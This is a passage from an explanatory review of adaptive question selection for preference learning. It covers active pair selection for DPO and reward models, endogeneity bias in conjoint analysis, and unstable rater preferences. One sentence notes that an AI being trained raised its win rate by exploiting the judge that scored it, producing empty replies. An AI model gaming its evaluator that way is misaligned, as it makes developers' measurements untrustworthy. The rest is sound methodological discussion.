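| MaxMinLCB | A strong reply and its toughest rival | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst reply | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest gap on optimistic estimates | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

All four rules that produced large gaps did well after DPO. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent replies but paired them with others almost as good, which left little for DPO to learn from. InfoMax, the rule most like those used in adaptive questionnaires, tied for last after DPO, but a reward model trained on its data did about as well as one trained on random pairs. So the best comparisons for training the AI may not be the best for training a reward model.

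Selecting pairs with large gaps also reduced the number of labels needed. DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than DPO on 60,000 pairs selected at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by any of the three older active rules. On three other sets of prompts, DRTS improved the model by 8.8 to 10.7 points, while random selection improved it by 3.3 to 5.2 points.

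However, the best DPO result came from DeltaQwen, which isn't adaptive. It always pairs a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and treats the larger model's reply as better without consulting a judge. For DPO, a gap in quality between the replies evidently matters more than searching for that gap adaptively. But DRTS and DeltaUCB produce data that work for more purposes. A reward model trained on DeltaQwen's data performed poorly, and the data did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in pairs that always come from the same two models.

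The evidence that large gaps help reward models is weaker. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the reward-model gains averaged 27.7 for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the table's figure for random pairs. The gains after DPO averaged 11.4 and 10.1, still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

### Why the results differ

One difference is where the replies came from. One model's replies to the same prompt are often similar in quality, whereas 30 models of very different sizes will usually produce both an excellent reply and a terrible one. Melikidze and colleagues tested this with smaller pools of models. DRTS did substantially worse with only the 15 largest models, but with the five largest and five smallest it remained competitive with the full pool.

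Two other studies from 2026 found that selection helped with replies from a single model, so the pool can't be the whole explanation. For *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter model write 16 replies to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 networks predicted the choice between every two replies, and the program selected the pair on which the predictions varied most for labelling. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the program selected "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

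With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched conventional training with 200,000. The tenfold reduction came from both active selection and continuous updating. The conventional method collected all its comparisons before training began, while the new one kept updating the model and collecting comparisons of its latest replies. A fairer baseline for active selection is a version that also updated continuously but picked two of the 16 replies at random for comparison. That version also beat conventional training, but by less than the one with active selection.

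Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, used selection to decide which prompts needed an outside label. The model wrote 20 replies to each prompt, and each member of an ensemble of reward models voted for the best. If the votes were split, the program requested a label. If they mostly agreed, the ensemble labelled a pair of replies itself. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, this gave a higher average win rate at every budget they compared than requesting labels for the same share of prompts at random.

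On a separate benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 15.3% with 31,500 outside labels, compared with 12.9% for ordinary online DPO with 64,000. The other two models reached about the same final scores as with the closest earlier method, but used roughly a third to two-fifths fewer labels.

The selection rules may therefore matter as much as the pool. Oh and colleagues also looked for large gaps, but measured them by the margin m, which comes from the AI being trained. DPO weights the correction from each comparison by 1 − σ(m). The weight is 0.5 for a new comparison with a margin of 0, but only 0.05 if the margin is already 3 in favour of the reply the judge prefers. Selecting the largest margins can thus waste labels on things the AI has already learned, unless the judge disagrees with the AI. The other three studies used separate reward models to choose comparisons.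 Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, so their results don't show whether a separate reward model would have worked better in their setup.

The studies also measured success differently. If the judge that supplied the labels also scores the results, the win rate can rise because the AI has learned to exploit that judge, as happened with the empty replies. Melikidze and colleagues used outside benchmarks, but one of them, AlpacaEval 2, moved far more than the others and had a large effect on the average. Without it, the average gain falls from 12.7 points to 8.3 for DRTS and from 4.6 to 3.6 for random pairs. DRTS still leads clearly, so the choice of benchmarks does not explain its success.

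### When people supply the labels

AI systems supplied the labels in all four studies, so the results don't show how human raters would respond to the selected pairs. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time on one benchmark. It also scored each reply separately, whereas a person usually sees both replies and may compare them. Singhal and colleagues used a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question, but people often change their answers. Asghari and colleagues added random variation to their simulated choices, but their simulated raters don't tire of difficult comparisons as people can.

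A recent test with human labels is less encouraging, though it involved movements rather than text. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks. With computer-generated labels, selecting comparisons by expected information gain was significantly better than random selection for three of the five. With crowdsourced human labels, it was not better for any.

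Zhou and Biyik suggest that the raters may have had different preferences, which a single reward model can't represent. The test is weak evidence against active selection, because no method predicted the human choices well, whichever comparisons it learned from. The labels also came from an existing dataset, so no program chose the order in which people answered questions.

Rules that avoid close comparisons have another problem when raters differ. *AERO* excludes a pair if the ensemble's predictions are too uncertain on average, roughly when the probability of either choice is between 29% and 71%. Singhal and colleagues regard such pairs as inherently ambiguous. But suppose half the raters are frank and half are cautious, and they compare a direct reply to the toothache question with a general one that includes a warning. Frank raters pick the direct reply 73% of the time and cautious raters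 27%, so a reward model trained on everyone's labels would predict 50%. The filter would discard the comparison that best distinguishes the two groups, and the developer would never learn that they disagree.

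## Statistical bias when questions depend on earlier answers

The rule for selecting questions can bias the estimates, even if respondents' utilities never change and their errors average out to zero. The cause is endogeneity, meaning that later questions depend on earlier answers, including the errors in them.

### How an error picks the next question

In *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, Hauser and Toubia (2005) studied utility balance, the rule of showing evenly matched pairs. They studied it in Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, the older commercial interview in which people answer on a scale, and analysed the smallest possible case, with two attributes and two questions.

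Suppose the respondent with the toothache question values directness at 3 and a warning at 2. The program first asks her to compare a direct reply without a warning to a general reply with one. The true difference is 1, but her mark on the scale is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, so she reports either 3 or −1.

Next, the program measures one feature by asking her to compare two replies that differ only in that feature. Under utility balance, it picks the feature that seems worth less, because that comparison should be closer to even. For simplicity, suppose she answers this question without error. The program then uses her first answer to work out the other partworth.

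| Error in first answer | First answer | Feature measured next | Estimate for directness | Estimate for warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | Warning | 5 | 2 |
| −2 | −1 | Directness | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | | 4 | 3 |
| True value | 1 | | 3 | 2 |

Both estimates are too high by 1 on average, which is 33% of the true value for directness and 50% for the warning. If the program had always measured the warning second, its estimates for directness would have been 5 and 1, which average 3, the true value. With utility balance, an error in favour of either feature raises the estimate for that feature, and no error lowers either estimate.

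The general case works the same way. Write the larger partworth as w₁, the smaller as w₂, their difference as d, and the error in the first answer as e, which averages zero. If e is at least −d, the program measures the second feature and e ends up in the estimate of w₁. If e is below −d, the program measures the first feature and −e ends up in the estimate of w₂. The average errors are therefore

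bias in w₁ = E[e · 1(e ≥ −d)] and bias in w₂ = −E[e · 1(e < −d)],

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second bias from the first gives E[e], which is zero, so the two biases are equal. An equal bias is a larger share of the smaller partworth. There is no bias if errors are never large enough to make the less valuable feature look more valuable. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix*, which accompanies the paper, contains the full proof.

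### The winner's curse

Hauser and Toubia trace the bias to the winner's curse, a problem known from auctions. If several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, the highest bidder has probably overestimated its value the most. Similarly, when a program picks the pair that looks most evenly balanced from hundreds of candidates, errors in earlier answers have probably made that pair look more balanced than it is. The respondent's preference then tends to be stronger than predicted, and the program raises its estimates too far.

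They tested this explanation with 1,000 simulated respondents and ten features worth between 0 and 100. With utility balance, the estimates were too high by 4.21 on average. When the program picked at random from the same pool of questions, the bias was 0.11, which could be due to chance. In another test, they kept the questions that utility balance had selected but drew new errors for the answers, and the bias again disappeared. This test is the most convincing because it shows that the questions cause bias only when they depend on the same errors that go into the estimates.

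### How large the bias is

The main simulation used ten features of a laptop bag, with true partworths of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. All 1,000 simulated respondents had the same partworths and answered 20 questions each. The estimates averaged 11.8 for the smallest partworth (18% too high) and 111.6 for the largest (12% too high).

Overestimating every partworth by the same percentage would not distort the trade-offs between features. But in this simulation, the partworth for a $30 price difference was 18% too high, while those of features worth more than $30 were too high by a smaller percentage, so the estimates understated what those features were worth in dollars. Respondents would have paid $150 for the most valuable feature, but the estimates implied $142. A manufacturer who could add it for $145 would have wrongly left it out. In a study of AI replies that uses reading time in place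 of price, the same error could make a useful but long explanation seem not worth reading.

Hauser and Toubia also looked at real answers about laptop bags. A program had randomly assigned 80 people to adaptive questions and 88 to a fixed questionnaire, and each answered 16 questions. The partworths were 42% larger on average with the adaptive questions. The partworth of a handle was higher than with the fixed questionnaire (55.5 versus 28.0), but that of a logo was lower (18.4 versus 24.3). Contrary to the theory's prediction, smaller partworths did not differ by significantly larger percentages.

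Endogeneity probably explains only part of the 42%, since it produced a bias of roughly 12–18% in the simulations. The two groups were also different people, and an earlier study of the method suggested that respondents spread their answers over more of the scale than balanced questions call for. That way of answering would also enlarge the partworths, separately from any bias caused by the choice of questions.

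Hauser and Toubia think the bias is usually modest. It is about as large as the ordinary error in people's answers, so it should affect only decisions that are very sensitive to the exact partworths. They still advise against utility balance for answers on a scale, because it also wastes questions. If every pair is evenly balanced, all the answers are close to zero, so they show how the features compare with one another but not how much any of them is worth. In the simulation, estimates from utility-balanced questions were 26.5% less efficient than those from a fixed questionnaire.

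Most studies of AI behaviour ask for a choice, not a mark on a scale, and balanced questions are more useful for choices. Hauser and Toubia simulated adaptive choice questions selected by the polyhedral method, found no significant difference in bias from a fixed questionnaire, and concluded that such questions do not appear to be biased. Estimates from choices can still be badly wrong if the analyst leaves out some of the answers used to select the questions.

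### Why the selection rule drops out of the likelihood

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that analysts can ignore endogeneity once they have the data, provided they follow the likelihood principle. This principle states that all the information the data contain about the partworths is in the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded data under each possible set of partworths.

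Call the questions x₁, x₂ and x₃, the answers y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the partworths w. Since the program starts with a set question, the likelihood of the whole interview is

P(y₁ | x₁, w) · Q(x₂ | x₁, y₁) · P(y₂ | x₂, w) · Q(x₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) · P(y₃ | x₃, w).

Each P is the probability of an answer under the response model. Each Q is the probability that the program picks a certain question given the interview so far. The program has access to the respondent's answers but not her partworths, w, so w doesn't appear in any Q. If the program always picks the highest-scoring question, every Q is 1.

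To calculate the posterior, the analyst multiplies the prior by this likelihood and divides by the sum of that product over all possible partworths. The Q terms appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. This cancellation is the formal basis for Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's argument that the posterior is the same as it would be if the questions had been fixed in advance.

### How both sides can be right

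This result is consistent with the two-attribute example, where the estimates were biased even though the example used every answer. To see why, suppose three kinds of respondent are equally common. The first values directness at 3 and the warning at 2, the second values them at 7 and 2, and the third at 3 and 6. The program chooses its questions as before, and the first answer is again off by 2 in either direction.

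Suppose a respondent's first answer is 3, and she then values the warning at 2. Her partworths could be 3 for directness and 2 for the warning, with an error of +2 in her first answer, or 7 and 2, with an error of −2. These cases are equally likely, so the posterior mean for directness is 5. The program measures the warning after any first answer of 3, so its choice of question doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

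Doing the same for every possible interview gives these averages:

| True partworths (directness, warning) | Average posterior means |
|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 4, 3 |
| 7, 2 | 6, 2 |
| 3, 6 | 3, 5 |
| All respondents: 4.33, 3.33 | 4.33, 3.33 |

For a respondent with partworths of 3 and 2, the estimates are too high by 1 on average, as in Hauser and Toubia's analysis. But some of the estimates for the other two kinds of respondent are too low, and the averages across the whole population are correct. Bias is the average error over repeated interviews with the same person. The posterior describes everyone who might have given a particular set of answers, so an estimate can be biased and still be correct on average across those people.

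The population averages are correct because the prior matches the population. If the analyst treated all partworths as equally likely, the posterior means would equal the original estimates and have the same upward bias. The analyst can therefore ignore the selection rule but still needs a good prior, especially when each respondent answers only a few questions.

### Keeping every answer

Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to choice questions in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*. They gave two conditions for estimates to be consistent, meaning that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. The interview must start with questions that don't depend on the respondent's preferences, and the analyst must keep every answer in the estimation.

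They illustrated the conditions with 10,000 simulated travellers who each made 16 choices among monthly transport plans. The first two choices were between randomly selected plans. For each later choice, a program offered the three plans, out of ten, that it predicted the traveller would like best. The true average value of access to public transport was 1.00. The table compares the estimates with and without the first two choices.

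| Last choice included | All choices | First two left out |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.960 | 1.911 |
| Fifth | 0.973 | 1.182 |
| Eighth | 0.983 | 1.041 |
| Sixteenth | 0.985 | 1.001 |

Leaving out the first two choices almost doubled the estimate early in the interview. The error shrank as the interview went on, because later offers depended increasingly on choices that were still in the data. It shrank faster for some estimates than for others. The average value of having any plan at all was −0.50, but the estimate without the first two choices was still −0.42 at the end. Danaf and colleagues caution that they have not proved that the error always shrinks.

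Omitting early answers causes this error because the next question then becomes evidence about the respondent. Without y₁, the probability of seeing question x₂ is

Q(x₂ | w) = Σ P(y₁ | x₁, w) · Q(x₂ | x₁, y₁),

summed over the possible first answers. This does contain w, so it no longer cancels.

For example, suppose half of all respondents are frank and half are cautious. A warm-up question asks them to choose between a direct reply and a general one with a warning. As before, 73% of those who pick the direct reply are frank. The program then asks those who picked the direct reply one question and everyone else a different one. An analyst who deletes the warm-up answers and gives everyone a 50% prior probability of being frank has the wrong prior for both groups.

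Thomas Otter showed that discarding the answers from before the tournament in the newer commercial interview makes hierarchical Bayes estimates inconsistent, according to conference proceedings from Sawtooth Software (2008). Researchers may want to drop early answers because people are still learning the task, or because the tournament looks like an ordinary choice questionnaire that they could analyse on its own. Fitting a separate model to the legal answers causes the same problem if a program alternates between medical and legal questions and uses the answers on each topic to choose questions on the other.

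Danaf and colleagues point out that Hauser and Toubia's simulation also omitted data. Its program used respondents' initial ratings of the features to choose questions, but the estimation left those ratings out. This omission may account for some of the bias in that simulation, but it can't account for the bias in the two-attribute case, where the estimation includes both answers.

### Information missing from the data

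Including every answer in the analysis isn't enough to avoid bias if the program also used other information to choose the questions. Danaf and colleagues give the example of a travel survey that offers car journeys only to people who said in a preliminary questionnaire that they were willing to buy a car. If the analyst leaves out those earlier statements, the analysis doesn't account for the link between being offered car journeys and liking cars.

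A language model that conducts the interview could easily cause the same problem. Suppose it asks a respondent about blunt replies because her comments sound impatient. If the analyst's model includes only her choices, it treats her as an average respondent who happened to get questions about bluntness, although impatient people may like blunt replies more than average. To avoid this, a researcher can either limit the program's input to data that the analysis will include, or include all of the program's input in the analysis. Picking some questions at random causes no difficulty, because a random draw is unrelated to the respondent's partworths.

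### When the response model is wrong

Factoring the likelihood removes the rule for selecting questions but not the response model, so errors in that model remain. The original polyhedral method is an extreme case because it assumed error-free answers. Toubia and colleagues note that it was most vulnerable to mistakes in the early choices.

A subtler mistake in the model can make people appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose everyone values a warning at 2 in a direct reply, which names a number of tablets, and at 0 in a general reply, but the analyst's model assumes the value is the same in both. A fixed questionnaire that tests warnings equally often in each kind of reply would give everyone an estimate of 1, which is wrong for either kind of reply but correct on average.

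An adaptive program might instead show mostly direct replies to people who like directness and mostly general replies to everyone else. It would estimate that a warning is worth close to 2 to the first group and close to 0 to the second. The developer would conclude that people who like direct replies care much more about warnings, even though all respondents value them in the same way. More answers would only make the wrong estimates look more certain. Many people's wishes for AI behaviour are conditional in this way, so an analyst should test for such interactions before interpreting differences between groups.

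### Averages over many people

Developers often want to know what a population prefers. Averaging everyone's answers can give a badly misleading estimate when the questions were chosen adaptively, even if nobody makes any errors.

Suppose people's values for directness and for a warning are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 6, so both average 3. The program first finds out which feature each person values less and then measures that feature. The measurements of each feature average 2, because the program measures directness only in people who value it less than a warning, and vice versa. In general, if the values extend δ on either side of the average, the average measurement is too low by δ/3, so the error grows as people differ more.

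In this example, the analyst could calculate both partworths exactly from each respondent's two answers, and the averages of those partworths would be correct. The error comes from pooling the measurements as if the program had assigned questions to respondents at random.

Hauser and Toubia fitted a single regression to the answers of 1,000 simulated respondents whose preferences differed. The estimated average partworth was 32.2, 41% below the true value of 54.6. Endogeneity within each interview raises estimates, while pooling different people lowers them. Hauser and Toubia warn that these errors may not cancel out, because the result depends on how much people differ on each feature.

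The real answers about laptop bags show a similar pattern. When Hauser and Toubia estimated each person's partworths separately and then averaged them, the results from the adaptive and fixed questionnaires had a correlation of 0.75, and the adaptive estimates were 42% higher than the fixed ones. When they ran one pooled regression for each questionnaire instead, the correlation was 0.39 and the adaptive estimates were 53% lower.

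Simple percentages of choices are no safer. If a program successfully balances every pair, about half of the respondents will choose each option, however popular a feature is. A finding that 50% of people chose the reply with a warning would then reflect how well the program balanced the pairs, not what the public thinks of warnings. A hierarchical model that estimates separate partworths for each respondent and includes every answer avoids this error, but only if its other assumptions hold.

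### What random questions restore

A researcher can get averages that don't depend on such a model by including some questions with randomly generated options. For each reply, the program could toss one coin to decide whether the reply is direct and another to decide whether it has a warning, regardless of earlier answers. If people choose 56% of the replies with a warning and 44% of those without, adding a warning makes people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a reply, on average.

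Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, explain why this comparison works. Because the program assigns features independently at random, replies with and without a warning are equally likely to be direct and go to the same mix of respondents. The comparison is valid even if utilities aren't additive or the logit model is wrong. But it assumes that earlier questions don't affect later choices. The result is an average over the other features in the study, so it could change if most of the replies were direct.

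Random questions at the start of the interview would provide simple averages for the population and satisfy Danaf and colleagues' requirement that the interview start independently of the respondent's preferences. The analyst should calculate the simple averages from the answers to the random questions alone, but also include those answers in the model that estimates each person's partworths. The simple averages would be less precise than if every question were random. With only four random questions out of every twelve, their standard errors could be up to 1.7 times as large as with twelve.

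### Checking the results as they arrive

Researchers who collect data online can look at the results every day and may want to stop once the answer seems clear. This is a separate problem, because ordinary significance tests assume that the sample size doesn't depend on the results. Molitor and colleagues simulated studies in which no feature affected people's choices, and tested for an effect after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. An ordinary test at the 5% level wrongly found an effect of one particular feature at some point in about 35% of the studies.

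The proposed alternative, an anytime-valid test, works like a gambler who bets against the claim that a feature has no effect. If the claim is true, the bets are fair at best, and a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. A researcher can therefore reject the claim as soon as the gambler's total reaches $20, however often she has checked the results. She can also calculate a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true effect throughout the study. These guarantees are approximate but become more accurate as the sample grows. In the simulated studies, the test kept false alarms below 5%.

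With this method, a researcher can stop collecting data when an effect is clearly different from zero, when its range is narrow enough, or both. If an effect is 25% larger than she planned for, the sample she needs is on average more than 20% smaller. However, the ranges are wider than ordinary intervals. Molitor and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 18,021 Europeans chose between hypothetical asylum seekers. Ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of the 27 effects, and the anytime-valid ranges did so for 20. A researcher who tests many features still has to correct for the number of tests, and must set the method's tuning parameter before looking at any results.

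A posterior doesn't need this adjustment, because a stopping rule that uses only recorded answers drops out of the likelihood for the same reason that a rule for choosing questions does. But the posterior still relies on the prior and the response model, while the anytime-valid test relies on random assignment of the features.

The method covers when to stop collecting data but not how to choose the next question. Molitor and colleagues leave experiments with adaptive options for future work. A developer whose questionnaire mixes random and adaptive questions could therefore use the method to monitor the random ones from the first respondent onward, but not to test simple averages of the answers to the adaptive ones.

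## When respondents have no stable preference to find

Every method so far assumes that a respondent has utilities and that her answers reveal them, with some noise. If she has no opinion, or forms a new one whenever someone asks, a program can still calculate a posterior, but there are no fixed partworths for it to find.

Suppose the respondent with the toothache question doesn't care how the assistant replies and picks at random. The program in the earlier example stopped once one kind of answer led by three, which took about six questions on average. With random answers, reaching that lead would take nine questions on average, and the program would then assign 95% probability to a preference she doesn't have.

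### Answers without an opinion behind them

Survey researchers call an answer with no stable preference behind it a non-attitude. The classic evidence comes from Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse estimated from congressional votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

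If people were gradually changing their minds, their answers in the third interview would match those in the second more closely than those in the first. For example, if 35% switched sides between each interview and the next, 65% would be on the same side in the second and third interviews, but only about 55% in the first and third. Converse found that answers in the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers in the second did.

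Converse explained this with a "black and white" model, in which some people hold a firm view and never change their answer, while everyone else answers at random. If a share s of people hold a firm view, the share who take the same side in any two interviews is s + (1 − s)/2. If 13 in 20 people take the same side both times, s is 30%. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions less closely, which he attributed to a small group who had really changed their minds.

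Random error could produce the same numbers. If everyone has a view but gives the opposite answer 23% of the time, 65% of people would also take the same side in any two interviews. With three yes-or-no answers per person and two equally popular sides, the two explanations predict exactly the same pattern of answers. Their predictions differ only with a fourth interview, and the difference is small. Under Converse's model, 39% of people would give the same answer all four times, compared with 36% under random error.

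Converse's best argument against random error came from people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers on that issue were much more stable, almost as stable as party loyalty, so the questions worked well enough for people who cared. This doesn't prove that everyone else answered at random, since they may have had weak views.

If the variation in a person's repeated answers is random error, averaging the answers reveals the person's view. If the answers are non-attitudes, the average is close to 50%, as it would be for someone who had thought carefully and found both options equally good. The logit model gives both people partworths near zero, so it can't distinguish them.

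### Preferences formed while answering

Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference draws on relevant values the respondent already has. She hasn't yet weighed them in this case, so her answer depends on which of them come to mind. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, based this view partly on preference reversals, in which people order the same options differently under two methods that ought to be equivalent. For example, someone may choose A over B but give B the higher rating. Slovic asked in what sense a preference exists if the order depends on the method.

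Constructed preferences can also fade quickly. In experiments by Simon (2008), people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. An adaptive questionnaire could therefore predict a respondent's last few answers well but predict their choices a week later badly.

Raters can also disagree because they read a word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each rater will give the same answer again. When raters read the question differently, the researcher should rewrite it, whereas a developer might respond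 to a difference in values by personalising the assistant.

| Source of variation | Answers to a repeated question | What their average shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Vary around one answer | What the respondent prefers |
| Non-attitude | Vary without a pattern | Nothing about her values |
| Constructed preference | Vary with what comes to mind | Her preference averaged over those occasions |
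| Different reading of a word | Stay the same | Her preference about something else |

### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Few raters had judged the same thing twice, so the researchers searched for similar prompts. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings. Two prompts from the same rater matched if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical prompts, was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. A rater counted as inconsistent on a matched pair if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

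By this measure, 136 of 683 matched pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. The researchers matched prompts, but PRISM participants rated replies, often several to the same prompt. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the rest, the rater may have thought one reply was better. The 56% figure probably has the same problem, because it is close to the rate in an appendix that covers about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts.

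In PluriHarms, all 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful, so a careful rater should score the two differently. The other three pairs made the same request in different words. For these three, 71% of the rating pairs differed by at most 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

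The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the same model gave a PRISM participant identical replies to the same prompt, and the participant scored them at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
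| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as misreading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by judging their content, for instance by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such a reply. They classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but that follows largely from the definition. The person who scored the greeting 10 and then 100 may have had no view of it, slipped with the slider, or compared it with other models' replies. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, where the researchers think the problem matters most. They also acknowledge that a set of only inconsistent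 ratings can't show how common non-attitudes are.

Their most striking result is that, for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Here they measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random. On average, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half.

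However, this ratio doesn't measure whether people contradict themselves. Suppose one privacy prompt asks which degrees bank executives hold and another asks for a pupil's personal records. Someone who scores them 5 and 60 varies more within the theme than someone who scores both 60, but may well have read them more carefully. The 18.6% is also hard to interpret because it may count both groups of changes found in simulated panels of five raters. In those simulations, 17 prompts changed label when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 did when they came only from the less consistent half.

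Ghafouri and colleagues consider several other explanations for their results. Raters may have been inattentive, but the inconsistencies persisted among those who passed attention checks, and they varied with the content. A statistical model could give each rater a separate noise level, but it would still not distinguish answers that contain no information from answers that are informative only under a particular wording. Averaging over many raters removes errors only if they cancel out, and Ghafouri and colleagues think the 13-point difference suggests they don't, though this argument depends on whether the ratio behind it is reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how common the problem is elsewhere and whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

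### The same choice on ten different days

Researchers have to repeat questions to find out how often people contradict themselves. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated some questions about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain. Participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. The analysis included 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

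Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person chose the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. In the second study, stability was over 99% for three easy pairs of patients and 86% to 88% for three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer, but most clearly leaned one way, since someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 repetitions would score about 59%. A person's answers to the same controversial pair on two occasions would agree roughly 80% of the time, compared with 65% in Converse's interviews, which were much further apart in time.

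For one of these pairs, people as a group split almost evenly between the two patients, 53% to 47%, even though individual stability was 86%. The split therefore came mostly from disagreement between people rather than indecision. A researcher couldn't have known this from asking each person only once.

People don't seem to have changed their answers out of haste. They took longer when they gave an answer other than their usual one to a controversial pair, for example an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. Answers were least stable when a person's estimated partworths gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

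Close choices pose a problem for adaptive questionnaires. They are the most informative about how a person weighs the features, as Boerstler and colleagues note, but people are also least likely to answer them the same way twice. The logit model already predicts more variable answers to close choices, so this pattern alone doesn't show that preferences changed. Someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently each day and still decide in a consistent way.

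Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Two models of the same simulated respondent, who always applied one fixed rule, agreed on 89%. The researchers concluded that real people change how they decide from session to session. But a person with fixed partworths who sometimes makes mistakes would also score below 89%, so a fairer comparison would have used simulated respondents who made mistakes.

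A larger study by much the same group found more direct signs of change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the same person agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart.

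The researchers divided participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. The 147 people who were stable on both measures tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and shifted the weight they gave to each. Models trained on individual choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. Some increase is expected, because no model can predict answers that vary at random. But in three of four tests, the errors for this group also grew with the number of questions since training, which random variation alone would not cause.

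A respondent who starts to ignore most features of the options may be tired, or may have worked out what matters to them. An AI developer should disregard the change if it comes from tiredness, but follow it if the respondent has worked out what matters to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which explanation is right, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

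### What instability does to question selection

Unstable preferences may affect an adaptive program more severely than a random questionnaire, because the adaptive program uses earlier answers to choose questions as well as to estimate partworths. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this in simulations. (Active learning is the machine-learning term for choosing questions adaptively.) Each simulated respondent answered up to 50 comparisons between options with 3 to 15 features. A linear model then predicted the respondent's choices in 1,000 new pairs.

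They compared random questions with two adaptive rules. One was BALD, the information-gain method of Houlsby and colleagues, and the other picked the pair whose answer was hardest to predict. The program estimated the weights the same way under all three. The table gives the results for BALD, which was generally the better adaptive rule.

| Simulated respondent | BALD compared with random questions |
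|---|---|
| Changes preferences early, 5 features | Better soon after the change |
| Changes preferences after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Similar or worse up to question 50 |
| Uses a decision tree, few features | Similar or worse |
| Uses a decision tree, many features | Slightly better |
| Uses a few interactions between features | Better |
| Uses many features that the model lacks | Similar |
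| Makes errors when answering | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Has weights that vary from question to question | Similar at almost every noise level |

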